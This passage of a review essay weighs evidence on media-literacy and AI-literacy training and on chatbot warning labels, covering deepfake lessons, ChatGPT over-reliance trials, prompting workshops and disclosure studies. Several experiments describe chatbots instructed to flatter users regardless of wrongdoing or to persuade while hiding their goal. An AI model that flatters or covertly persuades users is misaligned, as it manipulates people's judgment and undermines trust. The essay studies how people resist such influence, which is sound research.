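The text and visual lessons significantly improved recognition of fakes, by 7.5 and 13 percentage points, but the other three lessons did not improve it significantly. No lesson changed confidence significantly after the researchers corrected for making five comparisons.

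If we read the confidence ratings as percentages, people who had no lesson or the text lesson were well calibrated on average. The visual lesson raised accuracy more than confidence, which left people slightly underconfident. Only the feedback group was overconfident, by about six points. It had the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy on fakes. The difference in confidence between this group and the control group was not significant, but it is worth examining because it would have been significant if the trial had tested no other lesson. One possible reason for the higher confidence is that the fakes in the practice round contained fairly obvious errors, and people who did well on those expected to do equally well on harder ones.

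Geissler and colleagues write that confidence rose slightly with the visual, game and knowledge lessons, but in their figures, confidence in the game and knowledge groups was within 0.3 points of the control group's. Across all participants, confidence was only weakly correlated with recognizing fakes (r = .12) and real images (r = .16).

### Did people become more suspicious of real images?

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more skeptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive and does not rule out that effect. People who had the visual lesson recognized four percentage points fewer real images than the control group, and the results are compatible with anything from a small gain to a loss of nine points. Judging from the group averages, discernment improved (d′ rose from about 1.28 to 1.49), but people also became more likely to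 call any image fake.

This matters because two-thirds of the test images were fake. If the four-point loss is a real effect, the visual lesson reduces total mistakes only where more than about 23% of images are fake. In a feed where 5% are fake, people would judge about 80% of images correctly with the lesson and 83% without it.

The loss may have been due to chance, though. Geissler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 new participants, this time registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The visual lesson again raised recognition of fakes by almost 13 points, with hardly any loss on real images (83.1% compared with 83.3%). The game also helped people recognize fakes this time, but its players recognized only 74.8% of real images.

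The improvement from a few minutes of teaching was smaller after two weeks but may not have disappeared. In the main study, people who had the visual lesson still recognized five percentage points more of the fakes than the control group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. In the second experiment, the difference was nearly nine points and was statistically significant.

### Why feedback helped in one trial but not another

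The feedback lesson failed in Geissler and colleagues' trial, but a similar one worked in another study. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, showed 268 people 32 images, half of them real and half altered with ordinary photo-editing techniques. People who got no feedback classified 18.0 images correctly, only two more than expected from guessing. People who learned after each image whether they were right classified 22.1 correctly. Adding short lessons on the types of manipulation raised the score to 22.3, but the difference was not significant.

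General suspicion can't explain this improvement, because someone who called every image fake would have got only 16 right. But Hoq and colleagues gave participants feedback during the test, whereas Geissler and colleagues stopped giving it before the test. Hoq and colleagues therefore can't tell whether people would still do better without feedback, and they didn't test whether the improvement lasted. They also report no measure of confidence, although Geissler and colleagues' figures raise the question of whether feedback makes people overconfident.

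### Lessons on deepfake videos

Spotting deepfake videos may be harder to teach. *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025) tested 1,361 people in Switzerland with ten-second clips. Participants struggled to recognize high-quality deepfakes from what they could see. A brief lesson had no direct effect, though its effect depended on people's earlier experience with deepfakes and their media literacy. The main findings concern detection, not confidence or sharing.

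*Investigating the effects of an educational infographic and cognitive load* reports a more encouraging result from a preregistered experiment with 229 people. Participants watched twelve political videos, some real and some fake, and then judged their own performance. Those who had seen an infographic about deepfakes were more accurate at detecting them and at judging how their own performance compared with other people's.

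That second improvement could have occurred without any gain in self-knowledge. Suppose everyone believes they are at the 70th percentile, and the infographic moves the average person who sees it from the 45th percentile to the 55th. Average overestimation in that group shrinks from 25 points to 15, even though nobody's self-rating has changed. To show that the infographic improved self-knowledge, the researchers would need to find that self-ratings tracked individual scores more closely among people who saw it.

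The experiment also found that, on average, participants slightly underestimated their own scores but considerably overestimated how well they did compared with other people. For example, someone who got seven videos right might guess six and still assume that most people got five. A study that measures only one of these judgments could support either conclusion about whether deepfake lessons leave people overconfident, depending on which one it measures.

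### From judging to sharing

Lessons may affect which images people say they would share, as well as how well they judge them. Geissler and colleagues asked participants whether they would share each image on social media. The control group said they would share 14.7% of the fakes they had correctly recognized, perhaps because they found them funny or striking. The figure was 6.3% after the visual lesson and 8.8% after the knowledge lesson, although the knowledge lesson had not significantly improved detection.

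These reductions did not last until the two-week follow-up, and the second experiment did not reproduce them. In that experiment, people who had taken the knowledge lesson were significantly more willing than the control group, at two weeks, to share fakes they recognized. The results provide little evidence that the lessons reliably change even what people say they would share.

Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, recorded what people did instead of asking them. Across four experiments, 3,832 participants scrolled through a simulated social media feed and could like or share the posts. Partway through, they watched a 90-second video about either emotional manipulation or an unrelated topic. Earlier studies had found that the first video helps people recognize emotional manipulation when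 asked to look for it.

In the two experiments with real tweets, the video had no effect on how often people liked or shared emotional posts. It also did not reduce sharing in a feed of invented posts that used several manipulation techniques. It reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when researchers had written every post in the feed to test emotional manipulation, and the effect was small (0.16 standard deviations).

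The experiments with real tweets only indirectly test whether the video protects people from misinformation, because Wang and colleagues didn't select the tweets for being false, and an emotional tweet may be true and worth sharing. The failure with invented posts is more informative, because those posts did contain the manipulation that the video warns about. It suggests that people who can recognize a technique when asked may not look for it while they scroll.

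An Austrian study included in Anstead and colleagues' review measured both self-ratings and behavior. After a three-day workshop on health information, 14 schoolchildren rated their skills more accurately, and those who had rated themselves highly became more realistic. But when they searched for information online, experts rated only 10% of the websites the children opened as good or fair. The study is tiny, but self-ratings alone would not have shown how poor the children's choice of sources still was.

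### Do lessons raise confidence without skill?

Some evaluations can't answer this question because they measure only how people feel. Anstead and colleagues describe an evaluation of the game *MAthE* in which the 111 players said it had improved their ability to verify information, though nobody tested whether it had. The main experiments in this section measured performance, but few also measured confidence.

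| Study | Outcome | Did confidence move with accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| *Good News about Bad News* | Reliability ratings | Confidence rose and trust in fake posts fell, with no clear gain in discernment |
| Graham and colleagues | Truth ratings | Not measured |
| Hoes and colleagues | Accuracy ratings | Not among the main outcomes |
| Geissler and colleagues | Real-or-fake judgments, sharing intentions | No significant change in confidence; accuracy rose with two lessons |
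| Hoq and colleagues | Real-or-altered judgments | No measure reported |
| Vogler and colleagues | Detection of deepfake videos | Not among the main findings |
| *Investigating the effects of an educational infographic and cognitive load* | Authenticity ratings | Accuracy rose, and people judged their relative performance better |
| Wang and colleagues | Recorded likes, shares and viewing time in a simulated feed | Not among the main outcomes |

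The common claim that lessons make people more confident but not more skilled is therefore largely untested, and the few tests have had mixed results. The *Bad News* trial and the feedback lesson on AI-made images give it some support, though neither result is firm. The visual lesson and the infographic count against it, since both improved detection without making people more overconfident. None of these studies tracked confidence and sharing on a real social media platform.

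There is better evidence that some lessons make people doubt true information. Asking people how confident they are would not reveal this, because a person can be very sure that a genuine photograph is fake.

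## Does AI literacy training change how people use AI advice?

AI literacy training should help people accept good advice from an AI and reject bad advice, but it can fail by making them doubt both, as media-literacy lessons can. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested how training affected high school seniors' responses to good and bad advice in Estonia, and asked the students how much they had learned.

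Each student read one of two texts about ChatGPT, chosen at random. The control text was a brief introduction. The training text added an explanation of how ChatGPT produces its answers, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the training text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

The students then rated how much better informed they felt and worked on eight math puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students decided whether to use it and, if not, picked their own answer from four options.

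| Outcome measure | Control text | Training text | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels better informed about how ChatGPT works (1–4) | 2.77 | 3.37 | Yes |
| Feels better informed about using it wisely (1–4) | 2.77 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Feels better informed about its limits and risks (1–4) | 2.77 | 2.95 | No |
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% | No |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% | Yes |
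| Confidence in own answers (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.58 | No |

An evaluator with only a feedback form would probably have called the training text a success, because its readers felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, by 0.70 and 0.76 standard deviations. But the text had no clear effect on how often they accepted errors, and they rejected right answers more often, which suggests that it did harm.

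Even the self-reports were mixed. The training text covered ChatGPT's errors at some length, but its readers felt hardly better informed about limits and risks than the control group did. Puppart and Aru suggest that the readers may already have known about these.

Counting both kinds of error, readers of the control text made the right decision about ChatGPT's answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 57.2% for readers of the training text. Discernment (d′), estimated from the group averages, was 0.73 with the control text and 0.37 with the training text. At these error rates, the training text would reduce total mistakes only if more than about 71% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

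### What a trial with 36 students can show

These estimates are very uncertain because only 19 students read the training text and 17 the control text. Over-reliance was 7 percentage points lower with the training text, but the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point reduction to a 13-point increase. The reported p-value of .236 matches a one-sided test, which can detect only a reduction. A two-sided test would give about .47.

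A trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 28 points, half the control group's rate. To have the same chance of detecting a 7-point reduction, Puppart and Aru would have needed about 260 students in each group. Their title therefore claims more than their evidence supports. They call for larger studies but expect any effect to be fairly small, though their data don't rule out a large one.

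The increase in under-reliance is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 33 points. It was statistically significant (p = .025), as were the group differences on two of the self-reports, but Puppart and Aru compared the groups on at least seven measures. None of the three results would remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons.

Excluding students from only one group may also have affected the result. The researchers dropped five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the training text, about a fifth of those who received it, but kept inattentive readers in the control group, whose text took less than a minute on average. If inattentive students tend to accept whatever ChatGPT suggests, removing them from the training group would make that group accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, as the trial found.

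Some students may also have rejected ChatGPT's answer because they wanted to solve the puzzle themselves, rather than because they distrusted it. The researchers removed the rejected answer from the options to stop students from automatically declining and then choosing it. As a result, students who rejected a correct answer could not solve the puzzle.

Students who avoided over-reliance by rejecting a chatbot's wrong answer didn't often choose the right one, either. Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the correct option 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

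### Did the text make students generally suspicious?

Puppart and Aru's trial can't show whether the training text made people averse to ChatGPT's advice in general or only reluctant to accept its right answers, which would be much harder to explain. They doubt that it created a general aversion, because that should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall in their sample, and the true reduction could have been as large as the 18-point rise in under-reliance.

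Students' decision times are also consistent with general suspicion. Students who spent longer on the AI's wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −.41), which Puppart and Aru see as a sign that over-reliance comes partly from fast thinking. But students who spent longer on right answers also rejected more of those (.35). Slower students seem to have accepted less advice of either kind, so telling people to slow down might not improve their judgment. The training text also didn't make students slower.

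### A workshop with practice

A longer and more practical lesson had better results in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a two-hour workshop for pupils aged about 13 to 15. The pupils learned how chatbots produce text and why they make mistakes, discussed faulty answers, and then practiced in small groups. For each exercise, they got a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, and improved the prompt or asked a follow-up question if necessary.

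Two days later, these pupils and an untrained group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils didn't know that half of the prompts left out important information. For each problem, they used the suggestion or wrote their own prompt, judged the chatbot's answer, asked more questions if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

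| Outcome measure | Untrained | Trained | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% | Yes |
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% | No |
| Follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% | Yes |
| Score for final answers (of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 | Yes |

Trained pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been good, as they should have. Untrained pupils scored about four points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it, but trained pupils' scores didn't drop.

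The workshop may have made pupils more willing to change any prompt rather than better at recognizing poor ones. Trained pupils rejected more of the poor prompts but also slightly more of the good ones, and the difference between these two effects could be due to chance. Their average d′, which measures how well they told good prompts from poor ones, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for untrained pupils, but this difference was not significant either. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on their doubts, which would fit the large increase in follow-up questions.

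Pupils' self-reports were almost unrelated to their performance. Before the science problems, everyone completed a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI, including how useful and reliable they found it, and another about how they monitor their own thinking. The correlations with their final scores were .01 and .04. Neither questionnaire reliably predicted how pupils used the chatbot.

The trained pupils had also answered the AI questionnaire before the workshop, and none of its six parts showed a significant change after correction for multiple comparisons. An evaluator who relied on the questionnaire would have concluded that the workshop had done little. Self-reports were therefore less favorable than behavior, the opposite of the result with the Estonian text. However, the questionnaire asked about topics such as trust and fairness, not the skills that the workshop taught, and nobody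 had validated this version for pupils of that age. If Clerc and colleagues had asked pupils whether they had become better at writing prompts, they might have found a large increase in self-reported skill.

The study is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The school's timetable determined which classes took the workshop, so trained pupils may have been better at science to begin with. The analysis also treats pupils as independent even though classmates share teachers and lessons, so the results probably look more certain than they are.

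Absences could also have affected the results. Of the 162 pupils who initially took part, Clerc and colleagues excluded 27 who had attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 who didn't finish all six problems. Trained pupils therefore had to be at school on both days to be counted, while untrained pupils had to be there on only one. If pupils with good attendance also tend to do better work, this would have favored the trained group. It is unlikely to explain why trained pupils asked twice as many follow-up questions, but it might explain why their scores differed by one point out of 20.

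### Playing the part of a language model

Training may also help people resist an AI that tries to influence them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute online tutorial in which participants play a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate example answers and choose the response that earns the higher reward, while a score rises or falls with each choice. Some of the tutorial's examples deal with manipulation and persuasion.

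In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned American adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then chatted with an AI that asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money without giving a specific cause, or recommended a "featured" hotel. The researchers analyzed results from 274 participants.

| What the AI wanted | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
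|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no specific cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Choice of the featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All participants | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The overall reduction was barely statistically significant after adjustment for people's background (p = .045). An unadjusted comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about .06, and none of the three scenarios showed a significant effect by itself. The tutorial group also happened to have more people in the second scenario, where few participants paid anything. The difference would have been about 9 percentage points instead of 11 if both groups had had the same mix of scenarios.

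People who took the tutorial also rated their AI literacy higher than people who watched the video (55.2 versus 51.4 on a scale from 10 to 70). The difference was nearly 0.6 standard deviations, about twice the effect on persuasion in the same units. The tutorial did better than the video on both measures, but it looked more effective on the self-ratings.

Self-ratings also gave a misleading picture of what had improved. People who had taken the tutorial felt much better able to explain how developers train an AI, which it had taught them. They also felt better able to choose tools for programming one, which it apparently hadn't taught. But they rated their ability to notice and prevent AI influence, which the scenarios tested, about the same as the control group rated its own. People with higher overall self-ratings were no less likely to be persuaded, and the rise in self-rated literacy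 did not explain the tutorial's effect.

People who had taken the tutorial rated the AI as more persuasive than the control group did (5.2 compared with 4.4 on a seven-point scale), but fewer of them chose the hotel it promoted. From the ratings alone, the tutorial would have seemed to make people more susceptible to the AI's recommendation.

It isn't clear that the tutorial improved people's judgment. They became somewhat less likely to give money to a charity as well as to an AI with no good reason for asking, and the featured hotel may have been a good choice. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance, but they find some signs of discernment in the amounts people gave. Including people who gave nothing, the average charitable donation was about $50 after the tutorial and $47 after the video, while the average payment for no specific cause was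 $11 after the tutorial and $20 after the video. But only 11 people in each group paid the AI that gave no cause, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also knew they wouldn't lose any real money, and people may be more careful, or less generous, with their own.

### Practice, length or outcome measure?

The French workshop and LLMimic both had people make choices and see the consequences, while the Estonian students only read, so practice may explain the better results. But earlier experiments found benefits from reading alone. Puppart and Aru report that in *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021), a short text warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. They also describe a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

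These experiments used simulated AI systems, not ChatGPT, and rejecting a bare recommendation may be easier than rejecting a page of fluent reasoning. Chiang and Yin's text also described a particular situation in which the AI was less reliable. That could be more useful than a list of things that can go wrong, because people then know when to be careful.

Training length doesn't explain the differences well either. Morrill and Noetel's text took about as long to read as the Estonian one, and much longer training doesn't make people immune to AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 doctors worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into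 the ChatGPT suggestions available to a randomly chosen group. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group with errors scored significantly lower than the doctors who could get error-free advice. Because every doctor had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm from the errors.

The choice of outcome measure may explain more of the disagreement. Clerc and colleagues counted rewritten prompts and follow-up questions, which pupils had practiced two days before. This shows that pupils remembered the method and could apply it to new problems, a real achievement for a two-hour workshop. But pupils can ask a chatbot another question without recognizing that its answer is false. They may also have asked more questions because they thought their teachers expected it. The workshop didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, and the study didn't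 test whether they could.

Fan and colleagues counted how often people did what the AI wanted. By that measure, the Estonian text would have looked successful too. Its readers accepted 56% of ChatGPT's answers, right and wrong together, compared with 68% in the control group. That 12-point difference is close to the 11 points for LLMimic. The text looks harmful only when right and wrong answers are counted separately, which Puppart and Aru could do because they knew which answers were right.

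Other interventions have the same problem. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a disclaimer and two other changes to a chatbot's answers reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the chatbot.

Researchers could test whether practice matters by teaching two groups the same material for the same length of time, one through a text and the other through exercises, and then giving both groups a mix of right and wrong advice. None of these studies made this comparison, so the French pupils' better results are only weak evidence for practical teaching.

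### How courses evaluate themselves

Most AI literacy courses aren't tested in a trial. According to Xiao and colleagues, AI training for educators is usually evaluated when the course ends, and although some evaluations include knowledge tests, these measure recall rather than performance on a realistic task. Fan and colleagues observe that evaluations of AI literacy tools typically measure only self-rated literacy.

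The table compares what four courses measured. Three appeared earlier, including the Lehigh course on reviewing literature and the U.S. Navy robotics program.

| Course | Main evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Literature reviews with AI, Lehigh University | Self-rated confidence, intentions, students' own logs of AI errors | Whether students catch more of the errors they encounter |
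| AI modules for a U.S. Navy robotics program | Quizzes, a general AI literacy test, practical tasks | Whether the modules improved performance on the practical tasks |
| Database design with AI, Pennsylvania State University | Test of database knowledge, self-ratings, students' comments, page views | Whether students got better at finding AI errors |
| AI for Learning, for university educators | Chatbots that educators built and conversations with them | Whether educators would have done the same without the course |

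The evaluation of the database course used a proper test but missed a main purpose of the training. In *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes*, 13 students learned to design databases partly by finding and correcting faults in AI-generated work. Their average score on seven questions rose from 4.25 to 6.83. But the questions were about databases, and students answered the same ones before and after, so they may have remembered some of them. Weekly homework and quizzes also covered AI, but the only scores the paper reports for AI knowledge are from a survey at the start.

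The paper nevertheless concludes that this kind of teaching can improve "metacognitive calibration", or how well students judge their own knowledge. It bases this on the fact that students inspected and revised AI output during the course, but the assignments required them to do so, and the paper includes no measure of their calibration before and after. The student comments it quotes, including one about having had "a lot of fun", are about enjoying the class. They are a good result at Kirkpatrick's reaction level, but they are not evidence of how students handle AI errors.

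AI for Learning, the online course that Xiao and colleagues studied, offers much better evidence of what people do after being taught. It was designed to take nine weeks at about four hours a week, and it covered the abilities and limits of AI, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers. The 87 educators built 214 chatbots for their own work, mostly for students, and 36 of these reached their intended users.

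The instructions educators wrote for each chatbot show which lessons they applied. Except for 27 chatbots that still had the unedited template, every set of instructions described something the chatbot should do. Far fewer dealt with what could go wrong. About a third told the chatbot not to simply give students the answer, 10% mentioned hallucinations, and fewer than 2% mentioned confidentiality. Educators repeatedly tested and improved only 14% of the chatbots, and 74% of the later adversarial use by real users was of kinds the educators hadn't tried.

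An evaluator could easily misread these records too. Around 90% of the instructions gave the chatbot a role and described its users, but the course had provided a template with spaces for both. Educators rarely used techniques that the template didn't include. Only 2% of the instructions told the chatbot to reason step by step, for instance, although the course had taught this. The high figures may reflect the template rather than what educators had learned, and the low figures don't necessarily mean that they had failed to learn. For example, an educator who understands hallucinations may see little point in telling a chatbot to avoid them.

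An employer who only wants better chatbots may not need to know whether the improvement comes from the template or the lessons, unless staff will later have to work without the template. Removing the template for a randomly chosen half of the participants in a course would show how much they can do on their own.

As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations that provide AI systems or use them professionally to do what they can to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. This gives organizations a reason to offer training, but it doesn't require them to test anyone or to show that staff use AI more safely afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy, again without requiring evidence of any effect. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so the 2024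 wording may no longer apply.

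## Do warnings change what users do, or only what they think of the AI?

A warning costs much less than a course, and people can see it while they read an AI's answer. ChatGPT's standard notice tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Such a notice can prevent harm only if a user sees it, understands it, believes it applies to the answer on the screen, and acts on it, for instance by opening a source. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) draws a similar sequence of steps from older research on warnings in general.

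A warning loses some users at each step between noticing it and checking the answer. Suppose that 90% of users notice the warning, 80% of those understand it, half of those think it applies to their question, and 30% of those check the answer. Then about 11% of users check (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.108), but an evaluator who only asks whether people remember the warning will report 90%. Checking can also fail, which is why Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish attempts to verify an answer from successful ones in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of 18 studies. If half of the checks in this example find the error, about 5% of users catch it, including some who would have checked without the warning.

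People can misunderstand a message even when it looks simple. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels that show how confident the AI is. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already verified its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

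### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants had been in a conflict similar to one of four the researchers described, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable, and discussed their own conflict with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

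A random quarter of participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The basic label said that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- The sycophancy label said that it was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how right they thought they had been. They also rated their agreement with three statements about making amends, such as "I should apologize for what happened." The table shows how each label changed these ratings compared with no label, in standard deviations. The last two rows include 95% intervals.

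| Rating | Basic label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Its objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
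| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The two stronger labels significantly lowered all four ratings of the chatbot in the table, and the impact label also lowered the rated quality of its answers. No label significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a flattering AI without reducing its influence, so the warnings may offer "a false sense of protection."

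The experiment supports only part of this plausible conclusion. The last two rows are ratings too, although the paper's main figure calls them behavioral outcomes. Agreeing that "I should apologize" isn't a plan to do it, and nobody recorded whether any participant apologized. The paper also classifies the likelihood of using the chatbot again as a perception but willingness to make amends as influence. Both are statements about future conduct, and the labels did change the first. Ibrahim and colleagues write that warnings can reduce dependence on flattering AI, but showing this would require a record of whether people came back.

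The effects in the upper and lower parts of the table are also close in size. The impact label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was significant, and users' sense of being in the right by 0.09, which was not, but those two effects don't differ significantly. If the ratings are roughly uncorrelated, two effects in groups of this size need to be about 0.15 apart for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only the impact label's effects on moral trust and willingness to make amends are clearly that far apart. It moved moral trust by 0.16 in the intended direction and willingness to make amends by 0.01 in the wrong direction.

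The evidence for the smaller effects on perceptions is shaky. With about 650 people per group, an effect of 0.11 should give a p-value of about .05. The paper reports p-values of .010 to .012 for the impact label, which are too low for groups of that size, and it describes no correction for testing so many outcomes.

Ibrahim and colleagues decided before the experiment that they would conclude a label had no meaningful effect on people's judgment only if the 95% interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. By that rule, the basic and impact labels had no meaningful effect on willingness to make amends. The basic label's effect on feeling in the right is a borderline case, with an interval that reaches 0.15. The intervals for the impact label's effect on feeling in the right and for both effects of the sycophancy label include improvements of 0.17 to 0.20, so a meaningful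 improvement is still possible in those three cases.

It is also hard to judge how much an improvement of 0.15 would matter, because all participants used the flattering chatbot and the experiment can't show how much its flattery changed their judgment. If the flattery made people feel 0.3 standard deviations more in the right, a label that reduced that feeling by 0.09 would remove almost a third of the effect. And some participants had presumably behaved well, so a label that made everybody more apologetic would resemble the lesson that made Dana doubt right and wrong answers alike.

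Still, the intervals rule out a large benefit, so a banner is at best a weak remedy for flattery. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* by Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warnings did not stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

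Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and none of the labels changed that feeling. Earlier research found that flattery from other people affects us even when we recognize it as insincere. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users but assume that this happens to others. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning gives people a false sense of understanding and so makes them rely on AI more, but this has weaker support. One of the two studies they cite for it is the Estonian trial, in which people who read a text about ChatGPT accepted less of ChatGPT's advice than the control group did.

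### When a label tells people something new

A label can also fail because people already know what it says. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
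|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label before and during the chat | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label made no meaningful difference. This result is firmer than most of those for the flattering chatbot, because the researchers' test ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points. People noticed the label, since 97.8% recalled it afterwards. But at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those without a label wrongly remembered seeing one.

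Disclosing the chatbot's aim roughly halved its effect. People who saw its instructions, including the order to hide its goal, also rated the conversation as more manipulative. In this experiment, disclosure changed both what people thought of the AI and how much it influenced them.

The sycophancy label also described how the chatbot might behave, but it had little effect. This may be because the label was only about a general possibility, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted the instructions their chatbot was following, which gave users less reason to think the warning didn't apply. But the two experiments also differed in topic, chatbot and outcome, so this explanation needs a direct test.

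Support for a policy is also self-reported, and people who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their mind may not want to admit that it did. Less persuasion also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence, and they didn't compare how participants responded to sound and unsound arguments. If most of the arguments were sound, the disclosure may have stopped people from learning something.

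Participants could leave the chat after two rounds. Those who had seen the instructions rated the chatbot about five points colder on a 100-point scale than people who saw only the plain label. The chat logs show that they also sent slightly more messages than people without a label (3.4 compared with 3.0) and stayed longer, although their ratings might have suggested they would leave sooner.

### Longer warnings about health advice

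*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a longer warning works better than the usual one-line disclaimer. Of the 500 American adults in the study, 116 saw only the disclaimer. The other 384 read a series of cards. Each card named a risk of AI, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Some sets covered general AI risks and others covered risks in health, and half of the versions also explained why language models make such errors. Everyone then clicked through the same five conversations, in which ChatGPT answered questions about topics such as diabetes and loneliness.

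People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information (2.73 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13). This difference of 0.45 standard deviations is much larger than any effect of the banners on the flattering chatbot. Cards about health lowered trust by a further 0.26 standard deviations compared with general ones. Explaining how the errors arise had no significant additional effect.

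Zhou and colleagues had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to use AI, but average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers treat higher confidence as a sign of success, but it is unclear whether higher or lower confidence would have been better. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood language models less reported more trust and more confidence in their decisions. Some of that confidence was probably misplaced, so a drop might have been an improvement. To find out, the researchers would have had to test whether the decisions were good. They argue this is difficult in health because users often can't verify the answers, but doctors could mark the answers in advance, and other researchers have planted errors in medical advice to see who follows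 them.

The flat average also does not show differences between people. With the cards, people who did better on a test of AI knowledge became more confident about when to rely on AI, while those who did worse lost more trust but showed no matching change in confidence. If this is right, a warning may help people who already know something about AI make decisions, but only make others more wary. The evidence is thin because the knowledge test had just two questions and Zhou and colleagues ran 15 tests for differences of this kind. With that many independent tests, there is about an even chance that at least one will be significant by luck.

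Reading and rating a stack of cards is closer to a short lesson than to a warning, and few people would do it before asking a chatbot about a rash. The procedure may also have affected the trust ratings directly, because people who have just judged the importance of one AI risk after another may feel they ought to report less trust.

Changes in ratings may not last long, either. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues showed a chatbot's answer with or without signs of its confidence or its sources. These signs slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people found the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

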